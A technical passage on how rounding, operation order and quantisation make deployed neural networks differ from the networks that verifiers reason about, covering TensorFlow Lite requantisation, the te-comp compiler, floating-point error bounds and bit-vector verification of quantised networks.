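*A2Q* (2023) shows this effect in whole networks by shuffling the additions in a saturating accumulator, which changes the outputs and the accuracy. Some desktop processors saturate inside a single instruction. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra describe an x86 instruction, PMADDUBSW, that multiplies two pairs of 8-bit numbers and saturates the sum of the products at 16 bits. For 200·90 + 210·90 it returns 32,767 instead of 36,900. Whether the sum saturates depends on which products the program pairs, so a quantised network can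 give different results on a desktop machine and on an ARM device, even though both use integer arithmetic.

The same two researchers tested how much the choice of kernels, the code that implements a network's layers, matters on ARM. They ran a small image classifier on a Raspberry Pi 5 with two kernel libraries. In 32-bit floating point, switching libraries changed the output for all 1,000 test images but no predicted classes. The 8-bit version gave identical outputs with both libraries and on three other Raspberry Pi boards. They then compared 8-bit versions of two larger networks, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, on two processors with different multiply instructions. All outputs for 500 images per network were identical, as were all the intermediate arrays recorded for 50 of the images. The evidence that the processors ran different kernels is indirect, since it comes from documentation and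 running times.

Quantisation had a much larger effect. It changed the predicted class for 40 of the 500 images (8%) on MobileNetV2 and 34 (about 7%) on ResNet50V2. For each network, the 8-bit programs on the two processors predicted the same class for every image.

Fast convolution algorithms change more than the order of a sum. Winograd's method computes two neighbouring outputs of a three-weight filter with four multiplications instead of six. For inputs d0 to d3 and weights g0 to g2, the first output is

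(d0 − d2)·g0 + (d1 + d2)·(g0 + g1 + g2)/2 + (d2 − d1)·(g0 − g1 + g2)/2,

which simplifies to d0·g0 + d1·g1 + d2·g2. If all inputs and weights are 1, the correct output is 3 and the middle term is 2·1.5. An integer program that stores 1.5 as 1 returns 2. One that stores the doubled weights and halves the final sum returns 3, so an integer version can be bit-exact if its intermediate values have enough bits.

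### Two ways to round the same number

After a layer has added up its products, requantisation scales the sum back to 8 bits. In the scheme of Jacob and colleagues, an integer q represents the real number S·(q − Z), where S is the scale and Z, the *zero point*, is the integer that represents 0. If acc is the accumulated sum, the output is

q_out = Z_out + M·acc, with M = S_in·S_weights/S_out.

M is usually below 1. The compiler writes it as M0/2^n, with M0 between 0.5 and 1, and stores M0 as a 32-bit integer. The device multiplies by this integer and shifts the result right by n bits, which divides it by 2^n. The device has to round the result, and the formula above does not specify how.

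One choice is how to round ties. For example, −12 divided by 8 is −1.5. Jacob and colleagues point out that ARM's rounding-shift instruction rounds ties upwards and returns −1, whereas their rule rounds ties away from zero and gives −2. The instruction's upward bias significantly reduced the accuracy of whole networks, so they added code to correct it.

Another choice is whether to round once or twice. If acc = 4, M0 = 0.65 and n = 1, the exact result is 4·0.65/2 = 1.3, and rounding once gives 1. A program that also rounds the product turns 2.6 into 3, halves it to 1.5 and rounds that to 2.

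TensorFlow Lite uses both single and double rounding. In *Standardize TFLM Reference Kernels to Single Rounding Requantization*, veblush estimates that double rounding makes about 1.8% of results wrong by one unit. According to the same issue report, the mismatch reaches products when developers validate a model in Python with optimised kernels that round once, then deploy it with the microcontroller version, whose reference kernels round twice. The desktop version's reference kernels may also mix the two rules. A user's test of TensorFlow 2.21.0, *Mixed rounding behavior in quantized model using TFL Interpreter*, found double rounding in addition, multiplication and depthwise convolution (which filters each channel separately), but single rounding in ordinary convolution and fully connected layers.

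A requirement to be "bit-exact with TensorFlow Lite" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the version, the kernels and the rounding of each operator. According to its documentation, Arm's *CMSIS NN*, a kernel library for Cortex-M processors, matches the reference kernels bit for bit and follows the microcontroller version where the two versions differ. But it has one rounding switch for all operators, as the TensorFlow user points out, so no setting can reproduce a mixture of rounding methods.

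A published standard can leave the choice open too. TOSA, the graph-level representation that te-comp uses, has a rounding mode called INEXACT_ROUND. According to Johnson's *RESCALE adding INEXACT_ROUND mode support and tests*, the compliance test for this mode accepts any integer between a minimum and a maximum, so two implementations can both pass and still give different outputs.

The damage depends more on the direction of the errors than on their number. In *ZTA-Q*, Li, M and colleagues (2026) built an accelerator for TensorFlow Lite models and removed its rounding steps to see which ones mattered. Without any rounding, MobileNetV2 classified 67.0% of 1,000 images correctly, against 72.0% in TensorFlow Lite. With rounding after both the multiplication and the shift, it classified 71.0% correctly. On the full validation set of 50,000 images, accuracy with both rounding steps differed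 from TensorFlow Lite's by 0.04 percentage points.

The shift accounted for nearly all of the loss. Without a rounding step, a shift always rounds down, which lowers each result by about half a unit on average. Because these errors are in the same direction, they accumulate from layer to layer. In the deeper layers, all of the variants disagreed with TensorFlow Lite about equally often, but those without shift rounding differed from it by much more. Counting mismatched elements, as many test reports do, would not have revealed this difference in error size.

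### te-comp, pass by pass

Ngo's compiler te-comp uses many of these transformations. For convolutional networks it applies the following steps in this order.

| Step | What it does | Expected effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Import | Translates the 8-bit model file to TOSA | None if it keeps every rounding rule |
| Weight placement | Stores the weights in flash | None |
| Fusion | Merges several TOSA operations into one | None if it keeps every rounding |
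| In-place convolution | Writes some outputs over their inputs | None if nothing still needs the inputs |
| Kernel specialisation | Chooses loops and data layouts for each layer | None |
| Patch inference | Computes large layers piece by piece | Small accuracy loss, by the tool's own forecast |
| Memory planning | Assigns an address to each array | None if arrays in use never overlap |
| Lowering and C output | Writes loops, special instructions and C code | None if no sum overflows |

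After te-comp has fused a convolution with its rescaling and clamp, the generated C code computes all three at once:

out = clamp( ((acc·mult + round) >> shift) + Z, lo, hi )

Here >> is the right shift, and mult and shift together encode M. Without fusion, the rescaling would first limit the result to [−128, 127], and the clamp would then limit it to [lo, hi]. The second range lies inside the first, so limiting once to [lo, hi] gives the same result. The fusion is bit-exact as long as mult, round and shift stay the same.

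Other fusions remove a rounding. If a compiler merged a convolution with a later addition and kept the 32-bit sum in between, the result would usually be closer to real arithmetic but would no longer equal the result of the separate operations. Jacob and colleagues simulate quantisation during training, so they require the fused operations to round at exactly the points where the training did. Padding can also cause errors. Arm's engineers had to repair a compiler that fused padding with average pooling. Hall explains in *MLBEDSW-7223* that the rounding needed a zero point of 0 and the padding needed a different one.

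te-comp also has an optional pass that moves the zero point out of the inner loop, using

Σ w·(x − Z) = Σ w·x − Z·Σ w.

The last term is constant, so the compiler can add it to the layer's constant in advance. This is exact for integers, but only if padded positions contain Z. For example, with weights 2 and 3 and Z = 10, a pixel of 14 under the first weight and padding under the second should give 2·(14 − 10) = 8. A loop that skips the padding but still subtracts the full constant computes 2·14 − (2 + 3)·10 = −22.

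The specialised kernels mostly rearrange loops. For a convolution with a 1×1 filter, te-comp leaves out the two loops over the filter's height and width, which would each run only once. On Cortex-M4 and M7 processors it uses an instruction that multiplies two pairs of 16-bit numbers and adds both products to a 32-bit sum. It also computes two pixels and two output channels at a time. These changes affect only the order and grouping of integer additions, so they are bit-exact unless a sum exceeds 32 bits.

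It is less clear whether patch inference changes the function. If each patch includes every input pixel that its outputs depend on, the results should be identical. Yet te-comp's optimisation report for one image classifier lists a predicted accuracy loss of about 0.2 percentage points from this pass, and none from the other passes it recommends. The prediction may just be cautious. An engineer should treat the pass as changing the function until someone has checked the patch borders.

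On ten image classifiers, te-comp's programs need on average 38% less SRAM and 15% less flash than those of TinyEngine, the inference engine of the MCUNet project. They need less flash because te-comp generates only the kernels that a model needs, whereas TinyEngine links a library of 33 source files. The SRAM savings vary widely, with one model dropping from 266 to 45 KB, while the five that need the most memory under te-comp save between 8 and 17%. The TinyEngine figures come from that project's own repository.

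Ngo's evidence of correctness is that te-comp and TensorFlow Lite classified the same number of images correctly, 9 or 10 out of 10 for each network. Equal counts don't show that the two agreed on each image, since they could have failed on different ones. With only ten images, a fault that changes one label in ten would also go unnoticed about 35% of the time. The output differences of up to 9 units are more informative and less favourable, because bit-exact steps would have produced none. Even if 9 were a proved limit and not just the largest difference in a small test, the margin argument would guarantee an unchanged label only when the winning output led by more than 18 units, about 7% of the 8-bit range.

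Ngo attributes the differences to rounding that accumulates over about 50 requantisations, each of which gives a result within 1 or 2 units of TensorFlow Lite's. Mismatched rounding rules could explain part of this. Ngo's printed C code rounds once, whereas the user's test found that TensorFlow Lite's reference kernel for depthwise convolution rounds twice, although that test used a later version. Faults in the import step are another possible cause. Ngo fixed five bugs there, including rounding errors, a wrong combination of padding and convolution, mishandled negative scales and a poor approximation of softmax, the function that turns outputs into probabilities.

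An engineer could tell these causes apart by giving each te-comp layer the same 8-bit input as its TensorFlow Lite counterpart and comparing the outputs. Differences of one unit near a rounding boundary would suggest a different rounding rule. Larger differences, or differences only at image borders, would suggest a bug. Ngo lists checking the rounding at each intermediate layer as future work.

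## Dealing with floating-point rounding and operation order

Unlike integer sums without saturation, floating-point sums can change with the order of the additions. In real arithmetic 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 equals 1, but 64-bit floating point gives two answers:

- (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 2^53 − 2^53 = 0
- (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

In the 64-bit format, 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53, just as 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24 in the 32-bit format. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, so the value of a + b + c can depend on which two numbers the program adds first. For example, (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 gives 0, but (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 gives 1. Both orders give 1 in real arithmetic, so a property proved using real numbers may fail on a device that computes 0.

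Rounding can break a theorem even when nobody reorders anything. SoftSign, a cheap replacement for the sigmoid, divides x by |x| + 1. Over the real numbers it never decreases as x grows. In a benchmark of neural-network C code, Manino and colleagues give two 32-bit inputs for which it does:

| x | Denominator in 32 bits | Exact SoftSign | SoftSign in 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.0 | 16.0 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |
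| 15.00000286 | 16.00000381 | 0.93750001 | 0.93749994 |

The second denominator should be 16.00000286. The 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it, so the addition rounds up to 16.00000381, and the larger denominator lowers the quotient by more than the larger numerator raises it.

The output drops by only 0.00000006, but any drop violates the property "never decreases". An engineer can instead prove the weaker property that a larger input lowers the computed output by at most about 0.00000024. This bound holds because the addition and the division each contribute a relative error of at most 2^-24, which puts each output within about 0.00000012 of its exact value. The weaker property is enough if the rest of the system tolerates a drop of that size.

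### How much damage rounding does

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can invalidate a verifier's results about whole networks. They checked image classifiers with MIPVerify, a complete verifier, and ran them with five PyTorch implementations of convolution, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. For each implementation, they found pairs of images within the permitted distance of each other where MIPVerify had found the classification robust around the first image, but the implementation put the second in a different class.

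They also changed a single pixel by less than a millionth, and the outputs jumped irregularly. No ReLU switched on or off, so rounding alone caused the jumps. The implementations' outputs already differed after one layer, so an image that is adversarial for one implementation may not be for another.

Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable to rounding error because they accept a true property however small its margin. Verifying a slightly stricter bound, such as y ≤ 0.545999 instead of y ≤ 0.546 in the two-input example, helps only if someone has proved that the rounding error cannot exceed the extra 0.000001. Jia and Rinard warn that tuning a verifier's parameters cannot repair an unsound treatment of rounding.

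Incomplete verifiers underestimate robustness, possibly by enough to cover rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a certifier that Tobler, Syeda and Murray had formally verified for real arithmetic. The certifier uses a *Lipschitz constant* L, an upper limit on how much the winning class's lead can change per unit of change in the input. If the lead at an image exceeds L·ε, no change of size ε can alter the classification.

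On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the distances people normally certify, 0.141 to 0.3, a search among images with 8-bit pixels found no false certificates. Murray then altered the parameters to enlarge the rounding errors. The altered digit classifier was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search found a nearby image that the network classified differently. On the other two networks, the search refuted 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates.

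Rounding in 32-bit floats is probably a small danger for a network that the engineer's own team has trained, though this is not proven. It is a real vulnerability if the network comes from an untrusted supplier, because neither accuracy tests nor a certifier that assumes real arithmetic would detect an alteration that exploits rounding.

### The theoretical and the deployed problem

Szász and colleagues made the operation order part of the problem statement. They distinguish two verification problems:

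- theoretical: f(x) lies in D_out for every x in D_in
- deployed: g_e(x) lies in D_out for every x in D_in and every environment e in which the network may run

The environment in which a network runs determines the precision and the order of operations, among other things, and may vary from run to run. A verifier that is sound for the theoretical problem can therefore be unsound for the deployed network.

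Interval arithmetic shows how. A careful verifier rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact real result. For the sum at the start of this section, the two orders give:

- (2^53 + 1) − 2^53: [2^53, 2^53 + 2] − 2^53 = [0, 2]
- (2^53 − 2^53) + 1: [0, 0] + 1 = [1, 1]

Both intervals contain the exact answer, 1. But if the verifier subtracts first and the device adds 1 first, the device returns 0, which is outside the verifier's interval, [1, 1].

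Interval bounds contain the deployed value if the verifier carries out the device's operations in the device's order and at no higher precision. Suppose the device adds a and b, and the verifier's upper bounds on them are A and B. Then a + b ≤ A + B. Rounding never swaps the order of two numbers, so the device's rounded sum cannot exceed the verifier's A + B rounded up. The same argument works for the lower bound and for each later operation. The precision condition matters because, in the earlier example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, a 64-bit verifier computes the interval [1, 1], which excludes the 0 that a 32-bit device computes.

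If the order of operations is unknown, the verifier has to cover every order the device might use. Ten numbers can be grouped in more than 34 million ways when they are summed. Szász and colleagues argue that verifying the deployed network is much harder computationally than verifying the theoretical one. They also tested several well-known verifiers on networks built to behave differently in deployment than in verification, and all of the verifiers gave wrong results for the deployed networks.

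Even when the order of operations is known, the leading verifiers need a separate allowance for the network's rounding. They use linear bound propagation, which substitutes the layers into one another, so its additions differ from those the device performs. GPUPoly, a graphics-processor version of ETH Zürich's ERAN verifier, adds such an allowance to every product. According to Murray, most other robustness verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, assume that the network runs in real arithmetic.

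### Fixing the order

On a server, a model's developer does not control the order of its sums. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra explain that the width of the vector units and the runtime's choice of kernel determine this order. They add that NVIDIA, in the documentation for its cuDNN library, does not promise bit-for-bit reproducibility across processor architectures.

Rounding and operation order are easier to handle on small devices, because a single-threaded C loop adds its products in the same order on every run. A C compiler keeps that order unless an option such as "fast-math" permits regrouping. The engineer can therefore read the order from the generated code, either disable fused multiply-adds or include them in the model, and verify exactly those operations.

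When the order of additions is fixed, the proof still depends on the mathematical library, because the C standard does not specify how accurately exp or tanh must round. Manino and colleagues note that MUSL, a small library, guarantees correct rounding for the 32-bit square root but only small errors for other functions. Another library, CORE-MATH, rounds its functions correctly but has no square root.

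Some software replaces results closer to zero than the normal range allows (about 10^-38 for 32-bit floats) with zero. Murray found that TensorFlow does this for 32-bit networks and offers no supported way to turn it off, so a trained model may produce different outputs in TensorFlow than on a device that keeps such numbers.

A proof that assumes one order of operations applies only to a build that uses that order. *CertiSum* (2026), a study of reproducible training, points out that a fixed order makes each implementation repeatable, but two implementations with different fixed orders can still produce different results. If a kernel library's supplier reorders a loop, the engineer has to verify the network again.

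Exact accumulation avoids this dependence by adding all the terms without rounding in a very wide accumulator and rounding once at the end. The correctly rounded sum is unique, so every order gives the same bits. This is demanding on a microcontroller because products of 32-bit floats range from 2^-298 to almost 2^256, so an accumulator that holds any sum of them needs more than 550 bits. *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (2013) describes a less demanding variant that cuts all the numbers at the same bit position, adds the leading slices exactly and then, if necessary, adds the next slices. This result is also reproducible, but the number of slices limits its accuracy.

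### A bound that holds for every order

Instead of fixing the order, an engineer can bound the error of all orders at once. In the standard model of floating-point arithmetic, each operation returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where |δ| ≤ u. The *unit roundoff* u is 2^-24 for 32-bit floats. In a sum of n products w_i·x_i, each product is rounded once by its multiplication and then takes part in at most n − 1 additions. It therefore picks up at most n factors of the form 1 + δ. If nu < 1, the combined factor differs from 1 by at most

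γ_n = nu/(1 − nu),

and the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most

γ_n · Σ |w_i|·|x_i|.

Each term in a sum of n terms goes through at most n − 1 additions, however the terms are grouped, so the bound holds for any order. The bound also covers a fused multiply-add, which only removes a rounding.

For n = 1,000 in 32-bit floats, nu is 1,000/16,777,216, and γ_n is about 0.00006. If the absolute values of the products add up to 50, the sum is off by at most 0.003. The bound is much tighter if the order of the additions is known. If a program adds the products in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, each product goes through at most 10 additions, which makes 11 roundings including the multiplication.

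| Format | γ for 1,000 products, any order | γ for 1,000 products, added in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit float | 1.1 × 10^-13 | 1.2 × 10^-15 |
| 32-bit float | 6.0 × 10^-5 | 6.6 × 10^-7 |
| 16-bit float | 0.95 | 0.0054 |

With 16-bit floats and an unknown order of operations, the bound on rounding error is almost as large as the sum of the absolute values of the products, so it is nearly useless for proofs.

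The two-input example shows how to carry the bound through a network. Storing a weight as a 32-bit float also rounds it, which adds one more factor to each product.

1. Each product in the hidden layer has three roundings, and γ_3 is about 1.8 × 10^-7. The absolute products add up to at most 0.97 for h1 and 1.29 for h2, so the errors are at most 1.8 × 10^-7 and 2.4 × 10^-7.
2. ReLU never enlarges a difference.
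3. The output weights turn these errors into at most 0.7·1.8 × 10^-7 + 0.55·2.4 × 10^-7, or about 2.6 × 10^-7.
4. The output layer adds rounding of its own. With four roundings and absolute terms of at most 0.98, that is about 2.4 × 10^-7.

The total is 5 × 10^-7, a thousandth of the margin of 0.0005. By the margin argument, the property still holds under 32-bit execution, whatever the order of operations.

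Murray does the same for larger networks. If D is the error bound before a layer, the bound after it is α·D + β. Here α is slightly more than the weight matrix's *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. β is the rounding error the layer adds, which grows with the size of the layer's inputs. Before each layer, the method uses the previous layer's error bound to check that no sum can overflow, because the standard model does not hold if one does.

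The certifier observes the lead of the winning class at an image x, which already contains rounding, and has to guarantee it at every image within ε. It therefore subtracts two error terms, one for x and one for the worst nearby image:

observed lead − L·ε − E_x − E_near > 0.

The table shows the percentage of test inputs that Murray's certifier accepted for 32-bit networks. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit floats at the test input and used the measured sizes and differences to tighten the bounds. These bounds are still sound because they include the proved error of the 64-bit run.

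| Network | Real arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Tightened by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST, clothing | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS-1024, particle physics | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST-ByClass, 62 characters | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced, 47 characters | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

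The effect is small except on CIFAR-10, where the input vectors are 207 times as long as the change ε, compared with about 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass. Larger inputs cause more rounding error, while the lead that the certifier needs for L·ε stays modest. Depth and width do not explain the difference, since the networks for both datasets have the same architecture.

All six networks were trained with a method that keeps Lipschitz constants small, and the results could be much worse for an ordinary network. With 16-bit floats the certifier accepted nothing. GPUPoly's 32-bit mode verified 90% of the MNIST images, but at most 0.02% of the images for each of the four other image networks that Murray tried, because its allowances for rounding compound through the layers. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

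The verifier's arithmetic also introduces rounding errors. The earlier certifier avoided them by using exact fractions, but computing the norms for CIFAR-10 took tens of hours. Murray computes the time-consuming products in 64-bit floats, adds a proved bound on their error, and finishes in under 20 seconds.

#### Where the bound fails

Large terms that cancel are the main weakness. In 32-bit floats, 1,000,000 + 0.53 − 1,000,000 gives 0.5 if the program adds first and 0.53 if it subtracts first. If these are three products in a neuron, their absolute values total about 2,000,000, and the bound is about 0.36, more than half of the true result. The bound is pessimistic here, but the error of 0.03 is still a real danger. On the networks that Murray had altered to enlarge rounding, the certifier accepted nothing at the usual distances. This avoids false certificates but leaves the owner of such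 a network without a proof.

Computing the sensitive sums at higher precision can reduce rounding error. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (2025) identifies these sums by estimating each layer's sensitivity. Its analysis can guide the design, but it bounds the error only at a single input, not over all of D_in, and assumes that nothing overflows.

*TAO* (2025) gives a statistical bound that grows with √n instead of n. For 1,000 terms, √n·u is about 0.0000019, roughly a thirtieth of γ_n, before multiplying by a constant that sets the confidence level. The bound assumes that rounding errors are independent and average zero. Errors that all point in the same direction, like those from a shift without rounding, violate that assumption, and inputs chosen by an attacker may too.

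Some implementations do not fit the standard model. Winograd convolution transforms its inputs before multiplying, so γ_n for the original sum does not apply to it. *Monotonicity of Multi-Term Floating-Point Adders* (2023) describes hardware that adds several numbers at once and may not use standard additions. Murray's theory also does not cover sigmoid and tanh, which round internally.

Very small numbers are a minor problem by comparison. A product too small for the normal range has an absolute error of up to 2^-150 in 32-bit floats. If the device replaces such results with zero, each operation can add an error of up to 2^-126. For 1,000 products, these errors total only about 2 × 10^-35. Murray has worked out this extension on paper but not in Rocq.

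### Replacing floating point by fixed point

Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks as another solution, because integer addition does not round. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes an engine that runs whole transformer networks on integers. Its programs can split a sum across vector lanes or divide the work among threads without changing a single bit of the output.

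Multiplication produces extra digits, and the error depends on when they are rounded. *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024) compares rounding every product with adding the full products and rounding once. For 1,000 products, rounding each to the nearest step can cause an error of 500 steps, while rounding once causes an error of at most half a step, provided the accumulator is wide enough.

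Later layers can still enlarge the error. *Fixed-Point Code Synthesis For Neural Networks* (2022) derives an error bound for each neuron of a fully connected network, including the effect of converting the weights. The 2024 study computed such bounds for ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, but abandoned them as impractical because they grew too loose with depth.

Fixed-point arithmetic does not prevent errors from cancellation either. If a neuron's intermediate sums reach a million, a signed 32-bit number has only 11 bits left for the fraction. Adjacent values are then about 0.0005 apart, which is as large as the whole margin in the two-input example.

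### Computing only the digits that matter

*Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, 2026) proposes keeping real arithmetic and making the device's computation conform to it. The device would compute each number from its most significant part onwards and stop as soon as the result is precise enough to determine the network's next decision. ReLU, for instance, first needs only the sign of a sum, so if the leading part settles the sign, the program can leave the remaining digits until a later layer needs them.

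Ordinary digits do not suit this method because a carry from far to the right can change the leading digit. In 0.333… + 0.666…, no finite number of input digits is enough to determine whether the result starts with 0 or 1. The planned hardware therefore uses the digits −1, 0 and 1, so that it can output a leading digit early and correct it later with a negative digit.

Kushner and colleagues tried a software version on an image classifier, using 8-bit floats as the parts. In convolution layers with ReLU, 0.4% of 5.29 million comparisons needed more than one part, and none needed more than two. In max pooling, which finds the largest of several values, 18.3% of 3.63 million comparisons needed more than one part, and the worst needed 1,151. The very long computations came from exact ties, where two different calculations give the same real number, so computing more digits never separates them.

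The software exists but has a large overhead. The team is now developing hardware for it, a grid of simple units that pass digits to their neighbours, but reports no running times, memory use or energy figures for an embedded device. If the hardware works, a proof over the real numbers could apply to the device without a rounding bound, though a real-time system would still need a limit on the time spent on a tie.

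## Proving the property again on the quantised network

The most direct way to prove a property of a quantised network is to verify the integer network itself. The trained model then doesn't have to satisfy the property with any margin to spare, and the proof covers whatever the quantiser did to the weights. But the fastest verifiers are designed for real arithmetic and continuous layers, and an integer network rounds after every layer. An engineer can also keep the proof about the original network and bound the difference between the two networks. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) presents a tool for this.

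### What an integer network computes

To quantise a real number r, a tool divides it by the scale S, adds the zero point Z, rounds the result and clamps it to the range of the integer format:

q = clamp( round(r/S + Z), lo, hi )

For unsigned 8-bit integers, lo is 0 and hi is 255. The integer q represents S·(q − Z). Suppose a layer's outputs lie roughly between −0.5 and 1.5, and the tool sets S = 2/255 and Z = 64. The value 0.5455 becomes 133.55, which rounds to 134 and represents 0.549. The value 3 becomes 446.5, which clamps to 255 and represents only 1.498.

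Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, describe a layer with ReLU, as PyTorch quantises it, in four steps. For one output neuron with integer inputs x_i and weights w_i, these are:

1. a = Z_y + (S_w·S_x/S_y) · Σ (w_i − Z_w)·(x_i − Z_x) + b
2. n = round(a)
3. c = clamp(n, lo, hi)
4. y = max(c, Z_y)

The last step applies the ReLU, because the integer Z_y represents zero. A single clamp with a higher lower limit can replace steps 3 and 4.

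Earlier verifiers used a simpler scheme in which all zero points are 0 and every scaling is a shift by k bits:

y = clamp( ⌊(Σ w_i·x_i + b)/2^k⌋, 0, 2^N − 1 )

A proof for this scheme does not apply to a network that PyTorch quantised. Huang and colleagues present their method as the first exact one for the scheme popular frameworks use. The engineer still has to replace the real factor and the rounding in step 2 with the multiplier, shift and rounding rule of the actual kernel.

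### More bits can break a property

Suppose a tool rounds the weights and the constant of the two-input example to k fractional bits and leaves the rest of the arithmetic exact. The largest output is again at a corner, which is (0, 1) for every k in the table. There, y is the rounded 0.55 times the rounded 0.81, plus the rounded 0.1.

| k | 0.55 becomes | 0.81 becomes | 0.1 becomes | Largest y | y ≤ 0.546? |
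|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 35/64 | 52/64 | 6/64 | 0.5381 | Holds |
| 7 | 70/128 | 104/128 | 13/128 | 0.5459 | Holds |
| 8 | 141/256 | 207/256 | 26/256 | 0.5469 | Fails |
| 9 | 282/512 | 415/512 | 51/512 | 0.54604 | Fails |
| 10 | 563/1024 | 829/1024 | 102/1024 | 0.5447 | Holds |

The constant rounds up to 0.1015625 at both 7 and 8 bits. The weight 0.55 rounds down at 7 bits, which offsets the increase, but rounds up at 8 bits. A team that verified the 7-bit version and then added a bit as a precaution would therefore break the property.

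A device also rounds the values between layers. The limit of 0.546 is 69.888 steps of 1/128, so a 7-bit integer output may be at most 69. The exact output at (0, 1) is 69.875 steps. If the device rounds down, it returns 69, and the property holds for every input because rounding down can only lower the hidden values and the output. If it rounds to the nearest integer, it returns 70 and violates the property.

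Quantising the inputs can be enough to violate a property. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the network ReLU(2·x1 − 3·x2) + ReLU(x1 + 4·x2), whose output must be at least 2.7. Its weights are all whole numbers, so quantisation leaves them unchanged. At (0.749, 0.498) the real output is 2.745, but truncating the inputs to 6 fractional bits lowers it to about 2.687. Rounding them to the nearest step instead would give 2.75.

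Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) showed in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* that robustness can vary just as erratically with the number of bits. They built a network with one input, four hidden neurons and two outputs. One fractional bit is enough to represent all its weights exactly, so changing the precision affects only the rounding between layers. One of its outputs is 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. They placed the boundary between the classes so that the two-bit version is vulnerable around an input where the other two are robust. Around another input, only the two-bit version is robust.

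They then measured how often this matters on an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs. For 244 images, they compared the verdict of Reluplex, a complete verifier for real arithmetic, with an exact verdict on each quantised version of the network. The figures are percentages of the images.

| Bits | Only the real-valued network is robust | Only the quantised network is robust | Accuracy of the quantised network |
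|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0 | 3.3 | 73.4 |
| 7 | 6.6 | 1.6 | 91.8 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 92.2 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 94.3 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 95.5 |

Most of the 25% is probably ordinary misclassification, since the 6-bit network got 26.6% of the images wrong without any attack. A test of accuracy would have exposed that. At 8 bits, the usual choice, the old verdict was too optimistic for seven images out of 244. A test could miss errors this rare, but they are still too frequent to leave out of a safety argument. Attacks can't replace verification here, because at 7 bits a gradient-based attack missed about a tenth of the vulnerable images.

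A quantised network can also lose other properties with little change in its test error. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' maths scores and computed the most its prediction could change if only the student's gender were altered. The average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points at every precision from 6 to 10 bits, but the maximum change due to gender grew from 15 points at 10 bits to 22 at 6 bits.

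### Encoding the network as bit vectors

Giacobbe and colleagues obtained their exact verdicts from an SMT solver that reasons about bit vectors, which are integers with a fixed number of bits. The solver handles shifts, comparisons and overflow exactly as a processor would. For the 7-bit version of the two-input example, with inputs q1 and q2 in steps of 1/128 and rounding down, the formula consists of these parts:

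- 0 ≤ q1 ≤ 128 and 0 ≤ q2 ≤ 128
- s1 = 79·q1 − 45·q2 and s2 = −61·q1 + 104·q2
- h1 = 0 if s1 < 0, otherwise s1 >> 7, and the same for h2 and s2
- out = (90·h1 + 70·h2 + 1664) >> 7, where 1664 is the constant 13 in the finer steps of the sum
- out ≥ 70, the negated property

The solver turns each operation into a circuit of logic gates and searches for bits that satisfy all the parts. No such bits exist, so the property holds. If the engineer adds 64 before each shift to model rounding to the nearest integer, however, the solver can return the counterexample q1 = 0, q2 = 128.

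With two inputs of 129 values each, a program could try all 16,641 combinations. An image of 784 pixels that may each change by one step up or down has 3^784 variants, or about 10^374, so the solver has to exclude most of them without trying each one.

The formula must give every sum enough bits. Giacobbe and colleagues allow for the largest possible sum and assume that the device does too. Some x86 processors do not, and saturate sums at 16 bits. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra note that ONNX Runtime's documentation recommends a reduced range for these machines. Using that range changes the network that must be verified.

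The order of the additions does not change an integer result, but it greatly affects how long the solver takes. When the formula added the products one after another, as a device does, the solver Boolector took a median of 3 hours 25 minutes per image at 6 bits and reached the 16-hour time limit on every image at higher precisions. When the formula split each sum recursively into halves, the median fell to 18 minutes at 6 bits, and was 3 hours 41 minutes at 8 bits and almost 9 hours at 10 bits. Three other solvers failed even at 6 bits.

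Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, made the formulas smaller. They first push intervals through the integer network to find the range of every variable. Then they apply three simplifications:

- They delete cases that cannot occur. In the example, h1 and h2 never reach the top of the 8-bit range, which is why the formula above has no upper clamp.
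- They give each variable only the bits it needs. The sum s2 lies between −7,808 and 13,312 and fits into 15 bits, while the general formula for two products of 8-bit numbers reserves 18.
- They reuse multiplications. If the formula already contains 3·x, it can obtain 6·x by a shift.

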